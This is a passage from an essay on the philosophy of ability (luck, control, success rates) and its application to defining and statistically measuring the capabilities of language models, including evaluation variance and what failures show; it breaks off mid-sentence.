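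Suppose that Susie hits about one bullseye in 1,000 throws, always by luck, and that she will throw a dart at 3 pm. According to Mandelkern, there is obviously a 0.1% chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye then. If ability required control, the chance would have to be zero, because we already know that she has no control over where the dart goes. Yet it seems clearly true that she *might* be able to hit it. Saying that a 0.1% success rate gives her a little control doesn't help, because however low we make the rate, the chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye seems at least as high.

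People asked whether someone can do something might instead answer the easier question of whether she *will* do it. Mandelkern tests this with a case where the two answers differ. Ginger makes 10% of her free throws, and there is a 20% chance that the coach will send her in to take one. The chance that she will score is 20% of 10%, or 2%. But if the coach asks an assistant how likely it is that Ginger can make a free throw right now, the natural answer is 10%, which ignores the chance that she won't play.

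Mandelkern also tried this in languages with separate verb forms for "was able to" and "managed to". A Hindi speaker gave a 10% chance that Ginger "was able to" make a free throw yesterday, in the form that leaves open whether she made one, and a 2% chance that she made one. French speakers agreed about the corresponding French sentences. The sample is tiny, and the evidence about English is informal too. Still, the Hindi and French evidence helps to answer Kendrick, because a sentence that leaves open whether Ginger made a free throw can't simply mean that she managed to.

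In all these cases, the judgments follow one rule:

P(S is able to do A) = P(S does A, given that S tries to do A)

The rule fits the success principle well. The chance that Ginger tries and succeeds is the chance that she tries multiplied by the chance that she succeeds if she tries:

P(tries and scores) = P(tries) × P(scores, given that she tries) = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

The chance that she tries is at most 1, so the product is at most 10%, the chance that she is able to score. This rule therefore never makes trying and succeeding more probable than being able. We would expect this if the success principle is true, because a claim is at least as probable as anything it follows from.

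The rule also suggests a different explanation of Kenny's cases. There seems to be a 50% chance that Alice can draw a red card and a 50% chance that she can draw a black one. If so, one of the two claims is true, but we don't know which, and we shouldn't assert something that is as likely to be false as true. Before a coin toss, we also shouldn't say that the coin will land heads, but that doesn't mean it won't. Likewise, Kenny shouldn't say that he can spell "seize" correctly this time, even though there is a 50% chance that he would be right.

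This seems a better explanation than Kenny's. If the claim that Alice can draw a red card were simply false, it would be hard to understand why anyone would give it a 50% chance.

### Does this refute Boylan too?

Mandelkern thinks that a lucky success does show ability. If we know that Liam has never missed a rent payment, "What's the chance that he'll miss another?" sounds like a confused question, and anyone forced to answer would say zero. A presupposition of control would not explain why people answer 0.1% to the question about Susie. If claims about ability presupposed control, that question should sound confused too, or get the answer zero. If people ignored the presupposition, only the claim that it is possible for her to hit the bullseye would remain, and that is certain.

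The objection is weaker against Boylan's own version, which relies on indeterminacy. Some philosophers have long held that claims about an open future, such as "the coin will land heads", are neither true nor false in advance. People still give that claim a 50% chance, so these philosophers already need a way to assign probabilities to indeterminate claims. Boylan models ability on claims of this kind and could use the same method.

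Boylan's account might even give the right number for Ginger. Suppose that her only options are to shoot or not to shoot. The claim that she can score will turn out true if she shoots and scores, which has a 2% chance, and false if she shoots and misses, which has an 18% chance. In the remaining 80% of cases she never shoots, and the claim stays indeterminate. If people set those cases aside, the claim turns out true in 2 cases out of every 20, or 10%. People already treat bets this way, since a bet that Ginger will score if she shoots is normally called off if she doesn't shoot.

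So the probability judgments may not settle whether Mandelkern or Boylan is right, but they count heavily against any account on which a lack of control makes the ability claim plainly false. Those accounts include Fusco's and any that require a high enough success rate.

### Exceptions to the rule

Mandelkern admits that his rule sometimes gives the wrong answer. In one example, Susie steps into an elevator on the ground floor of a three-story building. Unknown to her, someone has crossed the wires, so the button for the second floor takes her to the third and vice versa. If she tries to go to the second floor, she will end up on the third. The rule therefore gives a zero chance that she can get to the second floor, but she can, by pressing the button for the third.

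In another example, David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would start paying attention to his breath and breathe abnormally. Mandelkern concludes that the rule holds only by default. He thinks some more complex conditional analysis will explain both the rule and its exceptions. His main candidate is the act conditional analysis, which also considers other things the person might try.

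Austin's golfer is a further problem for the rule. Once we know that he tried and missed, the chance that he holed the putt, given that he tried, is zero, so the rule implies that he wasn't able to hole it. Mandelkern mentions the golfer in a footnote to the breathing example, which suggests that he sees a similar difficulty there. But the success principle doesn't depend on the rule being right about misses, because someone can consistently hold that a hit proves a specific ability without holding that a miss disproves one.

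The rule also works for some things that don't try to do anything. If there is a 30% chance that an elevator's cable will snap under a load of 3,000 pounds, Mandelkern puts the chance that the elevator is able to carry that load at 70%. Here, the person loading the elevator does the trying. We could understand claims about what a language model can do in the same way, with the user doing the trying, and so avoid the question of whether the model itself tries.

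### Simple and intentional ability

Defenders of the control condition can reply that Mandelkern is using "able" in a different sense. The philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. If you roll a fair die and get a six, you were able to roll a six in the simple sense, since you did it. But you lacked the intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. If "able" has both senses, the success principle could be true of simple ability and the control condition true of intentional ability, without conflict.

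People care about the difference between doing something and doing it intentionally. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, gave 478 people short stories about someone who acts on a belief. In one, Alvin wants to congratulate whoever got a promotion. He wrongly believes that Ed got it and that a certain email address is Ed's. In fact Susan got the promotion and the address is hers, so his message reaches the right person by luck. In another version, both of his beliefs are correct.

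Participants rated their agreement on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating for the statement that the person had acted intentionally was 43 when the beliefs were correct and −10 when the success was lucky. Ratings for whether the person knew *how* to do the thing fell from 40 to 4. These results show that luck affects some judgments closely related to ability. They don't show that "able" has a sense that requires control, because participants did not rate whether Alvin was *able* to email the right person.

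Mandelkern doubts that "able" has such a sense when we talk about a single occasion. If it did, we could say of Susie's next throw, without contradicting ourselves, that there is no chance she can hit the bullseye but she might hit it. He can't find a way to hear this as true. It does sound contradictory, and Mele's distinction alone doesn't explain why.

However, the sentence becomes acceptable if we add "at will", as in "There is no chance that Susie can hit the bullseye *at will*, but she might hit it." Kenny similarly said that he couldn't pick out a red card *on request*. So English speakers can easily talk about the kind of ability that requires control, even if "able" doesn't express it on its own.

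The word "can" may also sometimes require control by itself. Schwarz (2021), in *Ability, control, and chance*, gives the example of Cyril, who doesn't know the first ten digits of pi. Cyril can recite them in the sense that he can say the words "three", "one", "four" and so on, but in another sense he can't, because he doesn't know which words to say. Schwarz thinks that only the second sense requires control, and that this control consists in knowing what one would have to do. It seems fine to say that there is no chance Cyril can recite the digits, even though he might guess them. Mandelkern could reply that this concerns what Cyril has learned, which is closer to a general ability than to what he can do on one occasion.

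The weaker sense also has strange consequences. Schwarz accepts that in this sense he can beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, since he would only have to move the pieces in a certain way. He is less sure that a program that takes any text and outputs a random string of symbols can translate *War and Peace* from Russian into English. It has a tiny chance of producing a good translation, but hardly anyone would call it able to translate. On Mandelkern's rule, there is only a tiny chance that the program is able to translate the book on a given run, which seems closer to the truth than simply saying that it can.

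### Do these judgments tell us what ability is?

People may be bad at judging the probability of an ability, since they make other systematic mistakes about probability, such as ignoring how common a disease is when they interpret a positive test. Mandelkern replies that people who are willing to think about such a mistake will take back their answer once it is explained to them. Nobody has found a similar way to argue people out of the 0.1% answer about Susie. He adds that his case doesn't depend on numbers, since it is enough that she *might* be able to hit the bullseye.

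A more radical reply is that we can't learn what ability is from facts about English. Mandelkern finds this hard to understand, because if "Susie is able to hit the bullseye" can be true when she has no control, then Susie can be able to hit it without control. He adds that anyone who dismisses judgments about language must also dismiss Kenny's, since the case that ability requires control also rests on what sounds right to say about cards and darts.

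That is a reply to anyone who defends the control condition by appealing to ordinary speech. But people might care about control for other reasons. A coach choosing a darts team wants players who can hit the bullseye when it matters, and won't care that Susie was able, in the ordinary sense, to hit it once. Mandelkern's argument shows at most that "able" isn't the right word for what the coach wants, at least when it refers to a single throw.

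### One success and general ability

The two sides disagree about the single throw, but both accept that Susie's bullseye doesn't show that she can hit bullseyes in general. Boylan explicitly limits his discussion to specific abilities. Mandelkern says that doing something once obviously doesn't show that a person can do it in general, and he finds it very plausible that general abilities involve control. So even if the success principle is true, one success shows only that the person was able to do it on that occasion.

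One success can still be good evidence of a general ability when luck is a very unlikely explanation. Kenny himself says a single performance may be enough if the task is difficult or complicated. His example is pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. A correct spelling of "seize" is much weaker evidence, because someone guessing between "ei" and "ie" will get it right half the time.

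Even a success that isn't luck may not show the ability it seems to show. Kenny also describes Pope Pius XII, who gave gracious speeches in English to American servicemen at the Vatican. Kenny had heard that an Irish monsignor wrote the speech and that the Pope learned it by heart with the help of an elocution teacher. The Pope's success wasn't luck, and he could presumably have given the same speech again the next day, but he couldn't speak English in the normal sense.

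## Is ability a matter of succeeding often enough?

A natural view, the threshold account, is that a person is able to do something if they succeed in a large enough share of the relevant attempts. On this view, the golfer who misses a short putt still has the ability, because he would hole most putts like it. Susie doesn't gain the ability by hitting one bullseye, since she would miss with nearly every other throw. Austin thought the same about the miss, and Kenny about the fluke, but neither the conditional analysis nor the possibility account gives both answers.

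The threshold account gives up the success principle. If Susie was unable to hit the bullseye even on the throw that hit it, trying and succeeding doesn't prove ability. Mandelkern's objection, that there still seems to be a 0.1% chance that she will be able to hit it, therefore applies to this account too.

### Jaster's success view

Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, defends a version of the threshold account called the success view. For abilities to perform actions, a simplified statement of it is:

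S has the ability to φ if and only if S does φ in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to φ

Jaster calls this proportion the *modal success rate*:

modal success rate = (relevant situations in which S intends to φ and does φ) ÷ (relevant situations in which S intends to φ)

A modal success rate differs from a track record, which covers only actual attempts. If Susie throws one dart in her life and hits the bullseye, her track record is perfect, but her modal success rate is still about one in 1,000. According to Jaster, Susie's track record is evidence of her modal success rate, but only the modal success rate determines whether she has the ability.

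To avoid a regress, Jaster writes "intends" instead of "tries". Many philosophers think that trying is an action. If it is, we can ask whether a person is able to try, and on her account, they would be able to if they tried often enough when they tried to try. Intending isn't an action, so the regress doesn't start.

The view also handles counterexamples to the other half of the conditional analysis, which Austin's putt doesn't challenge: the claim that anyone who would do something if they intended to is able to do it. Jaster considers a patient in a coma who would raise her arm if she intended to, but can't form the intention. If we hold the coma fixed, there are no relevant situations in which she intends to raise her arm. Her modal success rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so she lacks the sufficiently high rate that ability requires. The same reasoning applies to Lehrer's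 man, whose horror of red candy stops him from trying to take a piece.

Kenny's card example also fits this view, provided that succeeding half the time isn't enough for ability. Someone who intends to pick a red or black card always succeeds, while someone who intends to pick a red one succeeds about half the time. So a person can be able to pick a red or black card without being able to pick a red one.

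### Which attempts count?

A success rate is calculated over a class of attempts, and a single putt belongs to many classes. Jaster picks out the class by asking which facts we hold fixed. For a general ability, we hold fixed mostly stable features of the person, such as training and build, and let the circumstances vary. For a specific ability, we also hold fixed features of the occasion. In Jaster's example, Fred has learned to do handstands but has a broken arm. In most situations where he intends to do a handstand and has his usual strength and balance, he succeeds, but not when his arm is also broken. So he has the general ability but lacks the specific one.

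Suppose Austin's golfer holes 96% of three-foot putts, like the professionals in Gelman and Vehtari's data, but only 80% when a tournament depends on the putt. If a tournament depends on this putt, his success rate is 96% if we count all three-foot putts and 80% if we count only those with a tournament at stake. If there is also a bump in the grass that will knock the ball off line, and we count only putts with that bump, his rate may be close to zero. Jaster is unsure whether a golfer who hasn't seen such a bump even has the opportunity to hole the putt.

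If we hold everything fixed, including exactly how the golfer's hands will move, the only case left to count is his actual putt, so his success rate is 0%. Jaster calls an ability in this narrow sense a *particular ability*, and assumes determinism in discussing it. The golfer lacked the particular ability to hole his putt, while Susie had the particular ability to hit the bullseye, since her success rate on the throw that hit it was 100%.

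The threshold account therefore gives the same answers as the conditional analysis when the class of attempts is narrowest. It can treat a miss as compatible with ability, and a fluke as compatible with inability, only if the class also includes attempts that differ slightly from the actual one. Including them fits the broad reading of "could have" that Dennett and Taylor recommended, but Austin insisted on "conditions as they precisely were".

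A defender who wants to keep Austin's precise conditions could speak of a good chance of success instead of a high proportion of successes. Just before the stroke, the golfer may have had a 96% chance of holing the putt, even though he missed, while Susie had a 0.1% chance of the hit she made. This gives the right answers about the single occasion without counting other attempts. But if determinism is true, the golfer's chance given *all* the facts was zero. To get 96%, we have to ignore some facts, such as the coming wobble in his hands, so we are again choosing what to hold fixed.

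If there are infinitely many relevant situations, we also can't find a proportion by counting and dividing, so we need to decide how much weight each kind of situation gets. For a language model with a fixed prompt and settings, the sampling probabilities supply the weights. But they don't tell us how much weight to give one prompt compared with another.

### Where does the line fall?

Even when we agree on which attempts to count, we still have to say what share of them must succeed. A batter who gets a hit in 30% of his major league at-bats can hit major league pitching, and is among the best in the world at it. But a surgeon who completes a routine operation safely 95% of the time may not be capable enough for a hospital to let her perform it, since she harms one patient in 20.

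The obvious explanation is that more depends on the operation, but that seems to bear more on whether the surgeon *should* operate than on whether she *can*. Suppose she is the only surgeon on a remote island and a patient will die without the operation. Everyone there would say she can do it, although she is no more skilled than she was at the hospital. Perhaps the standard for "can" is lower on the island. Or perhaps she could do it all along, and people at the hospital only meant that she couldn't do it safely enough.

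Kenny guesses the spelling of "seize" correctly half the time, and says that he can't spell it. If a 30% success rate is enough for the batter, no single threshold for all tasks can make the batter able and Kenny unable.

One difference is that an untrained person would almost never get a hit off a major league pitcher, while anybody who guesses between "ei" and "ie" will be right about half the time. So perhaps ability depends on how far a person's success rate exceeds chance. That distinguishes the batter from Kenny, but it changes the account, because the success rate no longer determines ability by itself.

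High success rates can also come from luck. Suppose someone has to pick any card except the ace of spades from a full pack lying face down. They will succeed 51 times out of 52, or about 98% of the time. That is more often than the surgeon, so they meet any threshold the surgeon meets. Yet they have no control over which card they pick. People who accept the control condition will conclude that succeeding often isn't the same as being able. But it sounds natural to say that you can pick a card other than the ace of spades, with a small risk of failing, which suggests that the ordinary word "can" doesn't always require control.

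The blurred line between able and unable matters less. A batter whose success rate falls from 30% to 29.9% hasn't lost an ability, and many speakers are unwilling to call Kendrick's Bob, who hits one bullseye in ten, either able or unable. Many useful words have blurred boundaries, and Jaster thinks "able" resembles one of them in particular.

### Degrees of ability

"Can" works like "tall". Height comes in degrees, and the people talking decide, usually without noticing, how much is enough to count as tall. In Jaster's example, Lasse is tall compared with his friends at kindergarten, but not when he is struggling to reach a window sill. Likewise, a very poor driver may truly say that she can drive when a friend wants her to move a car across an empty parking lot, and that she can't when the friend wants her to take it across a crowded city. The two statements don't conflict, because they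 apply different standards.

So speakers draw the line, in light of what they need to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a doubt about a similar view, a version of the possibility account on which context determines the relevant worlds. It may seem implausible that a person's abilities depend on the interests of whoever is talking about them. The comparison with height partly answers this doubt. A change of conversation can change how much height counts as "tall" and how much skill counts as "able to drive", but it doesn't make Lasse taller or the driver more skilled. The answer is only partial because speakers also choose the class of relevant situations, and the driver's success rate varies from class to class. Once they have chosen a class, however, her rate within it doesn't depend on them.

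Jaster also gives an account of the degrees themselves. A person can be better at something by succeeding in more situations, which Jaster calls reliability, or by doing it better when they do it, which Jaster calls achievement. An archer's ability usually depends on reliability alone. For a weather forecaster, we care about both how often the forecasts are right and how precise they are. Jaster combines the two in what is explicitly a toy model:

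degree of ability = (*m* × *R*) + (*n* × *A*)

Here *R* is the share of the relevant situations in which the person does what they intend, *A* is a score for the quality of the performances, and *m* and *n* are weights that depend on the context.

Suppose one pianist always gets through a piece but plays it dully, with a quality of 0.5 out of 1. Another breaks down half the time but otherwise plays it beautifully, with a quality of 0.9. If we measure achievement by each pianist's best performance and give reliability and achievement weights of 0.5 each, the dull pianist scores 0.75 and the brilliant one 0.70. With weights of 0.2 on reliability and 0.8 on achievement, the dull pianist scores 0.60 and the brilliant one 0.82. The order changes even though their playing is the same. A concert agent and a recording producer might reasonably disagree about which pianist is more able.

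The philosopher John Maier holds that only general abilities come in degrees, and that on a particular occasion a person either has the option of doing a thing or doesn't. Jaster replies with the example of two equally good pianists, one of whom has drunk too much coffee this morning. She can still play a difficult piece here and now, but less well than the other. If that is right, specific abilities come in degrees too, and we don't have to say that the golfer either simply had or lacked the ability to hole his putt.

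If ability comes in degrees, it matters less where we draw the line, but success rates on different tasks still aren't on one scale. Kenny's 50% and the batter's 30% don't show that Kenny is better at spelling "seize" than the batter is at hitting. A success rate is informative when we compare people, or models, on the same task under the same conditions. Anyone deciding whether to use a model still needs a cutoff, but can choose one to suit the decision.

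### Harding and Sharadin's account of model capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin combine the threshold account with the conditional analysis. Roughly, they say that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They are interested in general abilities and want a definition that people who test models can use.

A tester must first define the task by choosing a set of *queries*, or instances of the task, and a condition for success on each. If the task is adding two-digit numbers, each query is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if its output is their sum.

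The tester must also separate the model from its background conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that takes a list of tokens and computes a score for each possible next token. They treat everything around this function as background, including the wording of the prompt, the sampling procedure and the random seed. They do this because testers routinely change these things and still think they are testing the same model. When a better prompt raises a model's test score, it is natural to think the model already had the ability and the prompt brought it out.

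The last question is what it is for a model to try. Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at the task. They suggest testing this by changing the input. Suppose the prompt is "What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, but not when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A wrong answer can pass this test, so a model can try and fail.

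With these pieces in place, their definition is:

A model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following reliably holds across queries: if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, the model succeeds at the task

To apply the definition, a tester runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that aren't attempts, and measures how often the rest succeed. Suppose a model trained to refuse certain requests refuses 900 out of 1,000 and succeeds on 95 of the other 100. Its success rate is 9.5% across all the requests but 95% across those it attempts, and the definition uses the second figure. Harding and Sharadin add that a result deserves less trust when the tester discards most of the outputs. They also exclude coincidental successes, such as copying an answer already in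 the prompt, because the model wasn't trying to do the task.

Their choice of relevant attempts is more generous than Jaster's. If a model fails with nine prompts and reliably succeeds with a tenth, they count it as able to do the task, because one favorable set of conditions is enough. On the success view, whether the model is able would depend on which prompts counted as relevant and how much weight each received.

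### A program that writes at random

The definition needs the word "reliably" because a model can succeed once by chance. Harding and Sharadin first consider a naive test that gives a model one query and judges its ability by the result. They then imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random, with equal probability, from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could produce any output that a language model could, so it could answer any question correctly. If it did so in the naive test, the tester would have to conclude that it had the ability, but Harding and Sharadin think UNIFORM has very few abilities.

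With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM's chance of producing one particular 20-token answer is about one in 10⁹⁴. Under a reliability condition, UNIFORM is therefore incapable of nearly every interesting task.

Harding and Sharadin don't say exactly how reliable a model must be, but they say that the threshold depends on the capability. For some harmful capabilities, such as writing hate speech, they say a single case may be enough to worry about. If a single possible case were also enough for ability, UNIFORM would be able to produce hate speech, since it could do so by accident. It seems better to read their remark as a claim about what should concern us. If a model produces hate speech once in 100,000 requests and receives a million requests a day, it will produce hate speech about ten times a day. That is a reason for concern whether or not we call the model "able" to produce it.

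### The lucky seed

Harding and Sharadin's definition seems to lead to a difficulty that they don't discuss. They observe that more specific abilities have fewer queries. Suppose the task is to prove one particular theorem, so that there is only one query. A model seriously attempts a proof on every run, but only one run in a million produces a correct proof. This model looks like the hopeless darts player, and we would expect the reliability condition to exclude it.

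But the seed is one of the background conditions, and the definition requires only that the model reliably succeed under *some* set of background conditions. If a seed happens to lead to a correct proof, the model should produce the same proof every time it runs with that seed and the same prompt and settings. Under those conditions it succeeds on 100% of runs, so the definition implies that it is able to prove the theorem.

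Such seeds almost certainly exist. If the number generator accepts any 64-bit seed, there are 2⁶⁴ seeds, or about 18 quintillion. If one in a million leads to a proof, about 18 trillion of them do.

The condition about trying doesn't solve the problem. Harding and Sharadin use it to exclude what they call "gerrymandered" background conditions, such as a prompt that gives away the answer. A model that copies from such a prompt isn't trying to prove anything, but the model with the lucky seed is, so the condition doesn't exclude the lucky seed. Changing the input may not help either, because they admit that for very specific capabilities *any* change to the input may be relevant to the task.

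They also consider requiring that the attempt be "practically available" to the model, measured by how likely the model is to make it. They suggest this for a different problem, where training has stopped a model from ever attempting a task. The requirement wouldn't exclude a lucky seed, because once the seed is fixed, the model is certain to produce that attempt.

Adding more queries helps, but it may not be enough. Suppose a model solves each of 60 problems half the time, and that its successes are independent. The chance that a given seed works for all 60 is one in 2⁶⁰, so about 16 of 2⁶⁴ seeds should work. For 100 problems, the expected number falls to about one in 69 billion, so there is almost certainly no such seed. But adding problems doesn't help if the background conditions can assign a different seed to each one. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function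 from queries to inputs, and their definition doesn't obviously rule out a similar function from queries to seeds.

The simplest solution is to count the sampling procedure among the background conditions but leave out the seed. The tester then fixes the temperature and measures how often the model succeeds over many random draws. For the theorem, it succeeds one time in a million, which isn't reliable by any ordinary standard. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly defines capability on a single problem by requiring the model's probability of solving it to reach a threshold, δ, to separate stable capability from "lucky guesses". A problem that the model has practically no chance of solving is out of reach, and other problems fall in between.

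Harding and Sharadin could easily accept this restriction. They already ignore which hardware a model runs on, because claims about capability rarely depend on it, and such claims rarely depend on the seed either.

Leaving out the seed isn't quite enough, because a prompt can be lucky too. Suppose the tester sets the temperature to zero, which removes the random draw, and puts a string of meaningless characters in front of the question. Different strings might lead to slightly different attempts, and one in a million might happen to lead to a correct proof. That string would work every time, just as the lucky seed did.

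A stronger restriction would require the model to keep succeeding when the background conditions change in ways that have nothing to do with the task. Advice such as "check each step" would probably still help if the tester reworded it, and would help with other theorems too, while the meaningless string would probably stop working if one character changed. Harding and Sharadin already expect a genuine attempt at addition to survive a change of wording, so this restriction would extend an idea they accept. But it would make their account more like Jaster's, since the model would have to succeed across a range of conditions and not just in one. Testers would then have to decide which conditions belong in the range.

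One could also deny that models have capabilities for single tasks. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* defines capability over "slices", which are groups of test items with similar features. On that view, a proof of one theorem is at most evidence that the model can prove theorems of that kind. A single success on a lucky seed therefore doesn't establish a capability, but the view also rules out some sensible claims. If a model proved a particular theorem on 90% of runs, it would be strange to deny that it could prove that theorem, however it did on others.

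The lucky seed may still be useful to somebody who can find it. If a computer can check the proofs, a user who runs the model three million times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one correct proof. The user then seems able to prove the theorem with the model's help, although the model would almost certainly fail on any single run. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it, and their definition covers only the first.

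## What does one failed sample show about a model?

One failed sample proves only that the model doesn't always succeed under those conditions. Whether it suggests anything worse depends on why the model failed.

Suppose a model gets a math problem wrong. It may solve the problem on 19 runs out of 20 and have missed this one by chance. The conditions may have been unsuitable, for example because the software cut the answer off early. The model may have made no real attempt, because it refused or answered a different question. Or it may lack the ability, in which case it would fail on nearly every run, no matter how it was asked.

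A model's failure resembles Austin's missed putt only if it happened by chance. The golfer was trying, nothing was wrong with the conditions, and he can usually hole putts like that. People who blame a model's failure on a bad prompt are blaming the conditions, an excuse that Austin set aside.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long used the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, an underlying capacity, and *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) adapts this distinction to language models. The paper defines performance as how closely a system's behavior meets the standard for success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating,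 or panic in an exam and perform badly despite being competent.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models mostly use the distinction between competence and performance to explain away successes. They use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the neglected mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) offers a rule for avoiding this mistake. We may infer from a failure that a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation of the failure allows for the model having that ability.

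Some of the experiments that Millière and Rathkopf discuss show how a test can hide competence. Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to grammar in two ways. They asked models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The models often did better on the second test, because the first also required them to make an explicit judgment about grammar.

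Geiping and colleagues built a model that can process a question internally for more or fewer steps before it answers. One question was about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because the "____ were too big". The model ranked the wrong answer, "jars", above "glow sticks" after a few steps, but reversed that order after more steps.

In both experiments, the researchers had evidence of competence separate from the failure. Without such evidence, people could excuse any failure by claiming hidden competence.

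People can also disagree about which skills count as part of an ability. Webb and colleagues found that models do at least as well as the average person on letter puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting letter positions, which models do badly unless they can run code. This is a good defense if the question is about analogy, but it doesn't help someone who needs a model to solve shuffled puzzles without running code.

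The distinction between competence and performance fits failures caused by bad conditions better than it fits chance misses. Ideal exam conditions would remove panic, but the golfer missed in conditions that didn't need improving. A model that samples its tokens may also miss occasionally in the best conditions. So competence, like ability on the threshold account, should require only a high enough success rate in good conditions, and a competent model can still miss.

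### Checking the conditions and the attempt

Bad conditions can make a good model fail almost every time. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school math. When the software stopped each answer after eight tokens, the model got one problem right, or 0.08%. When the limit was raised to 1,024 tokens and nothing else was changed, it got 93.18% right.

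Someone who saw only the eight-token test would see 1,318 failures and badly misjudge the model. More trials don't correct for bad conditions that every trial shares. The problem is easy to find here because every answer in the eight-token test hit the limit, compared with 0.2% of answers in the longer test.

The marking can also be at fault. Verma marked one saved set of the model's answers with three programs that pick out the final answer in different ways, and the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

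A model that refuses has obviously made no real attempt at the task, but a model can also give a normal-looking answer without making one. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked yes-or-no questions about who was in front of whom. On one set of questions, the small model Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" 96% of the time, although the correct answer was "no" for half of the questions. If the model had been working out the order, its answers should have changed when the order did.

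A model may also give a fixed answer like this when it can't do the task. Jiang and Zhai trained the same model further on related questions, rewarding correct answers. Only about 30 of the 600 training steps changed the model, yet its accuracy on the original kind of question rose from 55.5% to 87.5%. So little training probably didn't create the whole ability. But the trained model is a different model, so its success doesn't prove that the earlier one could have done the task.

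### How far one result should change our minds

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rightly warns that failing a single test doesn't prove that a model lacks a capacity, but a failure can still be strong evidence. Once we have checked that the conditions were good and that the model attempted the task, the remaining question is whether it failed by chance or lacks the ability.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats each attempt at a task as a draw with a fixed success rate, *p*, which we usually don't know. Attempts can turn out differently while *p* stays the same. One result is therefore evidence about *p*, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is.

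Suppose first that we have no idea how good the model is, and treat every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Bayes' rule tells us to give more weight to the rates that made the result more likely. A failure has probability 1 − *p* and a success has probability *p*, which leads to these formulas for any rate *x*:

P(*p* > *x*, after one failure) = (1 − *x*)²

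P(*p* > *x*, after one success) = 1 − *x*²

| | Before the trial | After one failure | After one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate above 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Success rate above 90% | 10% | 1% | 19% |

After one failure, there is still a 25% chance that the model succeeds more often than not, but it is now very unlikely to be highly reliable. A failure cuts the chance of a success rate above 90% to a tenth of what it was, while a success nearly doubles it.

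Now suppose we think that the model has either learned the task, in which case *p* = 0.95, or hasn't, in which case *p* = 0.02. We consider these equally likely. A failure has a 5% chance of happening if the model has learned the task and a 98% chance if it hasn't. After one failure, the probability that it has learned the task is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.98) ≈ 5%

One success would have raised the same probability to about 98%. In this situation, a single trial nearly settles the matter.

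One failure settles much less if the possible success rates are close together. If the choice is between *p* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.4, one failure only lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 40%. A failure also settles less if we already had good reason to trust the model. If we were 99% sure that *p* was 0.95 rather than 0.02, we should still be about 83% sure after one failure.

How much one miss shows depends on which success rates were plausible beforehand. The golfer's friends, who have watched him hole hundreds of short putts, would be foolish to change their minds about him because of one miss. When a new model fails at a new kind of task, nobody has a similar record to compare the failure with.

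### What a run of failures rules out

Repeated failures are stronger evidence, but they rule out less than one might expect. If the trials are independent, a model with success rate *p* fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is compatible with *n* straight failures at 95% confidence, we look for the rate at which this would happen 5% of the time:

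highest compatible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Failures in a row | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

After 20 failures and no successes, the model's success rate could still be nearly 14%, or about one run in seven. For a large number of failures *n*, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so it never reaches zero. The limit also applies only to the conditions the tester used, so a thousand failures with a bad prompt are weak evidence of how the model would do with a good one.

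### How much results vary between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much chance affects the results of AI agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. They tested three models at two temperature settings, with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

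The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination of model and scaffold. For example, Qwen3-32B with one of the scaffolds solved 107 tasks (21.4%) in its worst run and 132 (26.4%) in its best. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that researchers often report improvements of two or three points after a single run, but an improvement that small may be due entirely to luck.

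Results on individual tasks change more than the totals do, because new successes and new failures partly cancel out. The model Devstral-2 with the simpler scaffold solved 63.5% of tasks on average. In five attempts at each task, it would solve 76.2% of them at least once and 49.1% every time, so 27.1% would have both successes and failures.

These figures also let us estimate how often a second run would succeed after a failure. For a task with success rate *p*, the chance of mixed results in five attempts is

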